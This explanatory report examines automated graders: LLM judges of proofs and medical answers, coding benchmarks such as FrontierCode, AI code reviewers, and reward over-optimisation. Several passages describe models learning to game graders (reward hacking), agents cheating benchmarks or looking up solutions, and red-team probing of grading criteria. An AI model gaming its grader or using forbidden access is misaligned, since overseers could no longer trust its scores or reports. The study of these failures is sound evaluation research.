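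The influence of confident prose on graders is harder to measure because good work is often confident too. Gonzalez and colleagues used the density of LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians write formulas, as a sign of a polished, authoritative style. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher scores to work with denser LaTeX (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. A correlation of 0.17 explains only about 3% of the variation in scores, so this kind of style had a minor influence.

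A more direct test is to insert errors into a correct proof while keeping the style just as convincing. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 48 such solutions by adding faults, such as a lemma applied without justification, to correct answers to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Because they knew where the faults were and how many points to deduct for each, they could see whether a grader had overlooked one.

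Language-model graders can share a bias, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a rubric captures what experts mean. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five language models grade the same texts, then had another model rewrite the criteria on which the five disagreed most. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert ratings, the rewriting made the five models agree more with each other, but their agreement with the experts did not change detectably.

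### When the criteria match but the verdict differs

A grader can judge most criteria correctly and still give a misleading total. Suppose an expert correctly finds that a PaperBench attempt meets 21 of 100 equally weighted criteria, which is close to the best average score in the original study. A grader that agrees with the expert on 90% of the criteria the attempt meets, and on 90% of those it doesn't, would miss about 2 that it meets and wrongly credit about 8 that it doesn't. The grader would report a score of about 27% instead of 21%.

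HealthBench scores also vary with the grader. In *MeditronFO*, two models graded the same gpt-oss-120b answers against the same criteria. Gemma-4-31B gave them 59.9% overall, and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave them 69.3%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, the scores were 34.4% and 50.2%. OpenAI's earlier test of gpt-oss-120b, graded by GPT-4.1, had produced lower scores of 53.0% overall and 22.8% on the hardest conversations. OpenAI had generated its answers separately, but *MeditronFO* attributes the difference mainly to the grader.

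GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B both matched physicians about as well as other physicians did, yet the scores they gave the same model differed by 7 to 12 points. One reason is that the physicians' verdicts cover only the 34 consensus criteria. Gemma-4-31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on those criteria but more lenient on the thousands written for individual conversations, so no single correction could make their scores comparable.

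*MeditronFO* also compares a model's ratings with a clinician's overall verdicts. The clinician reviewed 60 machine-written items meant for training medical models and rejected 10. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the same items on five criteria and agreed fairly well with the clinician's ratings (weighted kappa 0.61). The researchers then tried rejecting every item that Gemini rated negatively on at least one criterion. This rule rejected 9 of the 10 items the clinician had rejected, but also 17 of the 50 the clinician had accepted.

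On the accept-or-reject decision, the rule and the clinician agreed on 42 of the 60 items, with a kappa of about 0.34. The rule rejected an item for any weakness, while the clinician could accept one with a minor weakness. The model also missed some serious faults, identifying only 3 of the 6 items in which the clinician found a factual error. These numbers are rough because they come from one clinician and 60 items, but they show how much the outcome can depend on how a benchmark combines its criteria.

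Graders and experts can also disagree because the rubric leaves something out. Suppose a report earns full marks on the invented drug-report rubric from the first section but recommends twice the safe dose. A grader and a physician could agree on all four criteria, and the physician would still reject the report. A better grader would not help, because no criterion mentions the dose.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined the rubrics in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark based on clinicians' conversations. It has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations, or about two per conversation. Different models agreed closely on whether a response met a given criterion, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. But when five models checked the rubrics for faults, in 89.1% of the conversations a majority judged that a criterion was missing.

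That percentage is uncertain because no clinician checked the models' findings. The models also agreed poorly about where each kind of fault occurred, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30. It is still plausible that many of these rubrics are incomplete, since two criteria can hardly cover everything that matters in a medical answer.

Dixit and Hosseini had firmer evidence about criteria that bundle several requirements. Some of these criteria award full points if the response meets "at least one of the following". The researchers split each of these into separate criteria, divided the points equally among them, and had the same grader mark the same responses again. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the responses and the grader. Splitting criteria that demanded "all of the following" raised scores, because responses could earn partial credit.

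The researchers acknowledge that clinicians would have to decide which version's scoring better reflects quality. A physician may, for example, want to give full credit for any one of several acceptable treatments. The changes did not alter the ranking of the six models the researchers compared, so faults of this kind may matter more for absolute scores than for rankings.

### Grading informal proofs

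Grading most mathematical proofs takes judgment, although mathematics should suit automated graders because a proof is, in principle, either valid or not. Most proofs are informal, mixing ordinary language with formulas and omitting steps that an expert reader can fill in, so the grader has to decide whether a missing step is obvious or a real gap.

Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs for 272 problems. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows only minor presentation faults. The table shows three of the seven graders. The two approximate values are calculated from the other figures.

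| Grader | Proofs passed | False accepts, as a share of proofs the experts failed | False rejects, as a share of proofs the experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its many false rejects offset some of its false accepts. GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest rate of false accepts, but the experts had rejected about one in six of the proofs it passed. These graders date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

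The errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted standard steps without explanation, while the models penalised proofs for leaving them out.

A language model was also stricter than human graders on student work. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares the model with teaching assistants who graded the same proofs. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the rating for a solution's quality 86.7% of the time, while graduate assistants and the model agreed 67.3% of the time. The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping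 steps that the course allowed them to skip.

Both patterns may occur because the models look for explicit reasoning. Students skip steps even when they understand them, so the models mark the students' work too harshly. AI-written proofs often spell out every step, which may make a faulty argument look complete.

Graders do better when they have a correct solution to compare with. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, two experts marked each of the 48 altered solutions from 0 to 7. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.76, and 85% of their marks were within one point of each other. With standard prompting, every model stayed below 0.70 even when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without either, the best result was 0.53, because the model had to work out what a correct proof looks like.

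The grading procedure also affected agreement with experts. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair each mark was. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.63 with this method, up from 0.45 when they took the most common of 16 separate marks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method requires a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot be used to check a proof of a new theorem.

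### When correctness is no longer in doubt

Proof assistants such as Lean avoid these problems for proofs in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. A polished style or a familiar argument doesn't affect the result. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but after that, an expert has little reason to dispute that the proof is correct.

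Mathematicians can disagree about what a correct proof is worth. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They do not dispute that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution, often for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, understanding may not keep up with the number of solved problems.

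The proof checker measures correctness perfectly, but correctness is only part of what the signatories value. Messick called this kind of gap construct underrepresentation. The signatories accept that AI may produce new ideas, but argue that these would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians to develop them and pass them on. The declaration includes no measurements of a decline in understanding, so its warning is based on experience.

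Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the idea that understanding is the one primary goal. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't consider either group wrong. For the second group, a proof is much closer to the goal.

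In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. On this view, a machine-checked proof is a tool that people can use before they understand it. The argument answers mathematicians who only need to know that a theorem is true, but it doesn't address those who want to know why.

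M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he objects that AI companies did not invent the use of results as a proxy for progress, since universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for the number they publish. His point weakens the case for blaming the companies but supports the declaration's claim that counting solved problems is a poor measure of mathematical progress.

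Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, suggests in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn the kind of academic credit traditionally given to proofs of open problems. A proof checker cannot decide whether an explanation is compelling, so mathematicians or language models would have to judge it, and they could disagree as easily as they do about an essay.

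## Can a grader be built to predict whether code would be merged?

Newer graders check much more of what a maintainer looks at than unit tests do, including the agent's own tests, the size of the change and its fit with the surrounding code. No one yet knows how well they predict a maintainer's decision. Maintainers wrote the criteria for FrontierCode, the most ambitious of these graders, but its launch report doesn't compare the scores with maintainers' verdicts on models' patches. AI reviewers, a cheaper alternative, accepted about half or more of the wrong patches in a November 2026 experiment.

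### How FrontierCode works

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's finding about rejected patches as one reason for building it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. A model receives the project's rules on testing, formatting and style, and a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

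The maintainer also writes the grading criteria and marks each as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a fault that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch. The grader uses a different method for each kind of criterion:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Run hidden tests, in some tasks after a language model has adapted them to the patch |
| Does it break other code or the project's build and style rules? | Run the project's own commands |
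| Do the agent's tests detect the problem? | Run them on the unfixed code, where they must fail |
| Does the patch change only what it needs to? | Apply limits on files, lines and sometimes the place of the change |
| Does the code suit the project? | Have a language model score the change against written instructions |

The check on the agent's tests fills a gap in METR's study, because METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests. A test that passes on the unfixed code cannot have detected the bug. But a test that checks nothing useful can also fail on that code, for example because it calls a function that only the patch adds. The method also suits bug fixes better than refactoring, where a good test should pass both before and after the change.

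The scope limits can specify which files a patch may change or must delete, how many lines it may change and how much the code may grow. A language model can also check whether an edit stays inside a particular function. These limits catch unrelated rewrites that ordinary tests would miss, but too tight a limit would reject a sound solution that needs more code.

Adapting the tests should prevent false rejects like the one in the Pylint task. Cognition's tool, mutagent, has a language model change the tests, or the application code around the patch, to match the names and error messages the agent chose. The tests then run as usual. The model may remove a real requirement along with an arbitrary one, as sometimes happened when Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen SWE-bench tests.

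### Two patches that behave the same

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the code. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel programs use for diagnostic messages.

The maintainer wanted multi-line warnings to go entirely through `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest with `std::cerr`, which writes directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so both versions would get the same result on any test of the program's output.

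The difference would matter if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file. With Opus's version, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so Opus's patch scores zero.

An example with two patches and a rubric with invented weights shows how much depends on that decision. Only the criterion about long warnings comes from the actual task.

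| Criterion | Blocker | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings print correctly | yes | 4 | met | met |
| Existing tests still pass | yes | 2 | met | met |
| The agent's tests fail on the old code | yes | 2 | met | met |
| Long warnings go entirely through `LOG_WARNING()` | yes | 1 | met | not met |
| Names and comments are clear | no | 1 | not met | met |

If a patch meets every blocker, its score is the usual weighted share of the criteria it meets. Patch A scores (4 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 10, or 90%. Patch B also meets criteria worth 9 points, but it fails a blocker and scores 0, the same as a patch that does not compile.

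The task asked for the new function in every warning, so a maintainer could reasonably object to Patch B. The score of zero is therefore a fair prediction that the maintainer would not merge the patch unchanged. But it is a poor measure of how much work remains, since the author could probably fix the problem in a few minutes.

Cognition runs each model five times per task and averages the results. If five attempts score 90%, 0%, 0%, 80% and 0%, the average is 34%, even though 40% of the attempts passed every blocker. Since no patch can score above 100%, a model's pass rate is never lower than its score.

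### What does "81% fewer errors" mean?

Lu and colleagues use the 81% figure for two different claims. In their opening summary, they write that FrontierCode has "an 81% lower false positive rate compared to SWE-Bench Pro". Later they write that it produces "81% less misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks", which covers both false accepts and false rejects and compares FrontierCode with more than one benchmark.

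As a made-up example, suppose an older benchmark makes 20 false accepts and 10 false rejects per 100 patches. Cutting only the false accepts by 81% would leave about 4 of them, so total errors would fall from 30 to 14, a drop of just over half. Cutting all errors by 81% would leave about 6. A grader can also achieve a low rate of false accepts simply by being strict, since one that rejects everything makes none.

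Both claims are about correctness. Lu and colleagues define a false positive as rewarding a wrong solution and a false negative as penalising a correct one. They base the figure on an analysis of agents' attempts but do not explain who decided which solutions were correct. SWE-Bench Pro is also easy to improve on because many of its tasks are broken. Even if the 81% is accurate, it does not show that a maintainer would merge the patches that FrontierCode passes.

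### Would the maintainers agree with the scores?

Lu and colleagues write that maintainers would approve any pull request that meets the criteria. To make this true, each task's author played a lazy or hostile programmer and tried to get a bad solution past the grader, then wrote a valid alternative to see whether the grader would wrongly reject it. The author also wrote four solutions meant to earn scores ranging from 0 to 100%. Devin looked for ways to cheat, and other developers and a Cognition researcher reviewed the task.

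These steps probably removed many faults, but they test the criteria mainly on solutions thought of by the person who wrote them. A model's patch may meet every criterion but have a flaw nobody anticipated, or it may break a rule the maintainer would waive after seeing the code. The launch post reports no new maintainer verdicts on models' patches, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

A proper test would resemble METR's study. Maintainers would review models' patches without seeing the scores, along with some human-written patches to account for how strict the reviewers are. They would also need to review patches that had failed a blocker. It would help if some reviewers had not written the criteria, because a maintainer who spent 40 hours on a task has firm views about the right solution.

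There is some evidence that FrontierCode's standard is stricter than the one maintainers normally apply. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which describes the October version, reports that the reference solution differs from the project's original pull request in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Audits often found unhandled edge cases in the originals, and in one case a security vulnerability. Fixing these flaws improves the reference solution, but maintainers had merged the originals with them. Cognition could measure the difference in standards by grading the original pull requests and publishing how many pass every blocker.

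A company choosing an agent may want a standard stricter than ordinary practice. But a failing score then means "a very careful maintainer should not merge this" rather than "the maintainer would not merge this".

### Scores since the launch

When FrontierCode came out, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, called Diamond, with 13.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Opus 4.8 also scored 34.3% on Main, which contains the 100 hardest tasks, and 51.8% on all 150. If these averages come from the same setting, its score on the 50 easiest tasks was

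(150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) / 50 = 86.8%

So 13.4% describes the model's results on tasks picked for difficulty, not how often maintainers would merge its work in general.

Version 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, such as looking up the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The table shows the scores Cognition published in October 2026 for version 1.1 on the Main tasks and for version 2.0.

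| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

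In September, Cognition promoted its own model, SWE-2, by citing its score of 50.0% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). A company that writes a benchmark and sells a model can gain from the choice of tasks and criteria even if nobody cheats. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI also lists the scores, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard.

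SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on version 2.0. Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from, also lost far more points than the leaders when the tasks became larger, which suggests that SWE-2 did not fall because Cognition had tuned it to the earlier tasks. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over to the new tasks. Cognition also published this result even though it was much worse for its own model, which counts in its favour.

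Version 2.0 draws on 55% more projects, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also gives more weight to what Cognition calls thoroughness, which is meeting requirements that an agent should infer without being told. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both.

Expecting a model to infer unstated requirements is realistic, since maintainers expect the same of human contributors, but a thoroughness criterion can be hard to distinguish from an unfair test. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro usually added missing requirements to the description, whereas Cognition omits some on purpose. An omission is fair if a competent contributor would infer the requirement from the code, but competent people may disagree about that.

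### What happens when every criterion must pass?

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, also combined tests with written criteria. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes 284 tasks from 18 projects: 124 questions about how code works, 90 requests to write tests and 70 refactorings. A solution has to pass the automated checks and meet every must-have criterion. A language model judges whether the solution meets the criteria.

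SWE Atlas runs the tests an agent writes on working code, where they must pass, and again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing, where they must fail. This method also works for tests that protect existing behaviour, which FrontierCode's check on the unfixed code would reject. It is still a weak check, because a test can easily detect that a whole function has stopped working but miss a subtle error.

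On refactoring tasks, the models passed the tests 60% to 80% of the time, but they met all the must-have criteria about 15 to 40 percentage points less often. They often left old definitions or unused imports behind, or didn't finish the restructuring. Tests cannot detect these problems because the program still behaves as before. On test-writing tasks, the gap was about 10 to 15 points.

Part of such a gap can come from the rule that every criterion must pass. Suppose a patch is flawless, but the grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a patch meets, and these errors are independent. With n required criteria, the chance that it rejects the patch is

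1 − 0.98ⁿ

The false-reject rate is then 18% with 10 criteria and 25% with 14. FrontierCode 2.0 has 43% more blockers than its predecessor, close to the 40% increase from 10 to 14. More criteria can capture more of the maintainer's standard, but each must then be more reliable to keep false rejects from rising.

Raghavendra and colleagues reduced this problem by having three experts audit each task and removing any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The audit is good evidence that the individual criteria are reasonable. However, a maintainer might agree with a criterion and still merge a patch that fails it, such as one with a leftover import.

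*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, by Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), describes a more forgiving rule. Their system, SessionFarmer, turns records of developers working with AI agents into benchmark tasks. A language model rates each patch three times on clarity, design and fit with the project, giving each quality a 0 for a fault that should block a merge, a 1 for acceptable or a 2 for clearly good. A patch passes if the median of the three totals is at least 3 and no quality receives a 0 more than once, so a patch can still pass if the model gives it a single mistaken 0.

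SessionFarmer also discards any task whose original human-approved patch fails this quality check. This avoids holding models to an impossible standard, but it also removes the cases where the grader and the developers disagreed, so the remaining tasks can't be used to measure how often they disagree. Developers at a company that used the system endorsed more than 94% of the task boundaries, descriptions and rubrics they audited for their own code. As with SWE Atlas, they reviewed the criteria, not the grader's verdicts on new patches.

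### Grading code without running it

FrontierCode needs 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task and a working copy of each project. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at Faros AI tried to do without both. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), they describe a procedure with three steps:

1. An agent explores the code as it stood before the fix and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria. It gives each a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential).
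2. A language model reads the issue, the patch and the criteria, without seeing the weights or the rest of the code, and decides which criteria the patch meets.
3. The score is the weighted share of criteria met.

The agent aims for 8 + L/12 criteria, rounded, with a maximum of 60, where L is the number of lines the human fix changed. A 17-line fix gets about 9. Writing a rubric costs about 25 cents, and applying it to a patch costs half a cent.

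The researchers scored 7,291 patches by fifteen coding systems on SWE-bench Verified and compared the scores with the test results. On a given task, a patch that passed the tests scored higher than one that failed about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure was slightly higher on tasks they had not used to tune the instructions, so tuning does not explain the result. They also ranked the systems by the average score of their *failing* patches, and the order almost matched the ranking by pass rate (correlation 0.97). This suggests that better systems come closer to a solution even when they fail.

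The method could help a company compare agents on its own code, where tests may not exist. Its basic limitation as a predictor of merging is that Gerek and colleagues tuned and checked it against test results, not maintainers' decisions. Some of its criteria cover things maintainers care about, such as unrelated changes. But among patches that passed the tests, those that resembled the human fix scored higher on the rubrics, so the rubrics may penalise a good alternative design. They can also miss faults that appear only when the code runs.

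### AI reviewers and plausible but wrong patches

A language model can also review a patch directly, without a task-specific rubric. Many teams now use AI reviewers because agents write code faster than people can check it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three AI reviewers on 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests or a comparison with the official fix.

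The reviewers were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each run at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. They had the issue, the code and the patch, and could write and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the official fix. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong patch.

| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
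|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, although the evidence for this was weaker for Sonnet. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted the patch in 290 of 495 reviews of wrong patches (59%) and rejected it in 27 of 315 reviews of correct ones (9%). When they rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the fault that the stronger tests had found, so most of these rejections were not lucky guesses.

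These rates let us estimate how much such a reviewer would help. According to the stronger tests, about 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong, so 1,000 passing patches would include about 167 wrong ones and 833 correct ones. A reviewer that accepts 45% of the wrong patches and 91% of the correct ones would let through about 75 wrong patches and 758 correct ones. It would be useful as a filter because it would reduce the share of wrong patches from 17% to 9%, but it would not remove them all, and it would also reject about 75 correct patches.

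The reviewers may have done better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks, so accepting the patch could have been reasonable. Without those patches, the experiment no longer shows that high effort helps. The researchers work mostly for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs an AI reviewer on every code change. Their finding that no setting was a strong safeguard therefore runs against their commercial interest.

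The experiment also tested only part of a merge decision. Shen and colleagues told the reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a serious functional fault, so comments on style, complexity, speed or security did not count against it. Opus's version of the `LOG_WARNING()` patch would probably have passed under those instructions, because it prints the right text.

### GitHub's ReviewBench

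GitHub released a benchmark for AI code reviewers in October 2026. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes it as using representative GitHub pull requests and an answer key drawn from several sources. The key lists the real problems in each pull request, and a reviewer does well if its comments identify them.

Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a piece of code, so any answer key depends on who looked for them. GitHub also sells Copilot, which reviews pull requests. The comparison becomes less fair as more of the key comes from Copilot's own comments, because Copilot is likely to find the same problems again.

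In a hypothetical example, Copilot supplied 40 of the 100 problems in an answer key. If it finds 80% of those again and 40% of the other 60, it scores 32 + 24 = 56. A rival that finds 40% of both groups would score only 40, even though it is just as good at finding the problems Copilot didn't supply. Publishing the source of each problem would let others recalculate the scores without Copilot's contributions.

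Even with a neutral key, finding problems is a different task from predicting a merge. A maintainer may agree with every comment and still merge the patch. Projects merged many agent-written refactorings that added new Pylint warnings, for example. To predict the decision, a reviewer would also have to judge which problems the maintainer considers serious enough to block the change.

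## What do models learn when an automated grader trains them?

Training with an automated grader makes a model more likely to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including work it scores highly by mistake. Rubric-based training has led to research plans that experts prefer, but also to medical answers that score higher on the rubric and look worse to judges who don't use it. Training on human approval has a similar weakness, because a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. It is less clear whether training on unit tests explains the poor quality of much AI-written code, since agents often lack information about a project's rules, which could also explain it.

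### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, such as eight patches for one issue.
2. The grader scores each answer. With unit tests, the reward is typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. With a rubric, it is the weighted share of criteria met.
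3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. The process repeats with new prompts.

In this invented group of four patches, the tests check only whether the code works.

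| Patch | Tests | Code | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | clear | 1 | +1 |
| B | pass | hard to read | 1 | +1 |
| C | fail | clear | 0 | −1 |
| D | fail | hard to read | 0 | −1 |

The two clear patches have advantages of +1 and −1, which cancel out, so the reward pushes the model neither towards clear code nor away from it. If patch D instead passes because the model added a tangle of special cases, the three passing patches have an advantage of 0.58 each, and patch C has −1.73. The advantages of the clear patches then add up to −1.15 and those of the unclear ones to +1.15, so training favours code that is hard to read, although no test measures readability.

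A small training step changes the average level of any quality roughly in proportion to that quality's covariance with the reward across the model's own outputs. A quality that the grader ignores can therefore rise if it usually accompanies high scores, fall if it usually accompanies low scores, or stay the same if it is unrelated to the score.

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that at one stage of rubric-based training, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups. Some of those answers may have been much better than others, but their rubric scores did not reflect the difference.

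### Keeping the best of ten

A simpler way to use a grader is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n outputs and the grader picks the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged, but it selects for the same things as training and is easier to analyse.

Let S be the grader's score and Q the true quality, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

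Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × E

where E is random variation that has a mean of 0 and is independent of S. The grader chooses by S alone, so E still averages zero among the chosen outputs. The expected quality of the chosen output is therefore

ρ × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 10, this is about 1.54.

The table uses a ρ of 0.6, close to the correlation of 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra's and experts' scores for research ideas. The last column shows a second quality, such as conciseness, that has a correlation of −0.3 with the score. All gains are in standard deviations.

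| Outputs to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in true quality | Change in conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | −0.97 |

With ten outputs, the chosen one is on average about as good as an output at the 82nd percentile. The score exaggerates the improvement, increasingly so as n grows. But the chosen output's true quality also rises with n as long as ρ is positive, so in this model even a mediocre grader is worth using.

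### Why the correlation can fall

Researchers usually measure ρ, the correlation between grader and expert scores, on ordinary work, but selection and training favour unusual work, where ρ may be lower. For example, longer ordinary reports often contain more facts, so the scores of a grader that favours length will match an expert's fairly well. Once training has made every report long, the longest may differ from the rest mainly in how much they repeat. If ρ among these new reports is 0.1, keeping the highest-scoring of ten improves quality by only 0.15 standard deviations on average. If ρ is −0.2, the same selection lowers quality by 0.31 standard deviations.

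Students coached for a machine scorer present a similar problem. On essays people wrote to fool the scorer e-rater, its scores correlated at only about 0.4 with human readers' scores, and coached students can use milder forms of the same tricks. In both cases, the students or models have adapted to the grader since anyone last checked its accuracy.

But the comparison fails in several ways. A student has to learn a trick from a teacher or think of it, and then decide to use it. Training requires no such decision because it reinforces whatever scored well, even if nobody has noticed why. A student also gets only a few scores, while a model may get many thousands. And an exam trick affects one student's mark, but a habit that a model picks up in training can affect its answers to every user. On the other hand, developers can stop the training, go back to an earlier version of the model and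 replace the grader, whereas a testing organisation can't make students forget their coaching.

### The first over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a model is pushed towards a higher score. Their graders were reward models, which learn from examples to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. They had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and used those choices to train and test smaller reward models. They then selected answers that a small reward model scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and tracked how the large reward model scored them.

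The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Quality peaks at d = α / 2β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 outputs. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was R = d(α − β ln d).

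Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. To prevent over-optimisation, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty had about the same effect on quality as stopping training early.

They also compared the curves with a model in which the score is true quality plus independent noise. This model is essentially the best-of-n model above, and it predicts that true quality never falls. Quality did fall, so the small reward models' errors could not have been well-behaved random noise.

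The effect can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it with methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not solve the problem.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly with the square root of ln M or K, whichever is smaller. M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and K limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation brings little benefit without more data. Adding data helps slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √(ln M) by only about 22%.

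The 2022 and 2026 experiments again used a model to supply the "true" score. Their curves show how one automated grader diverges from another, so they are only indirect evidence of how a grader diverges from experts.

### Training on rubrics

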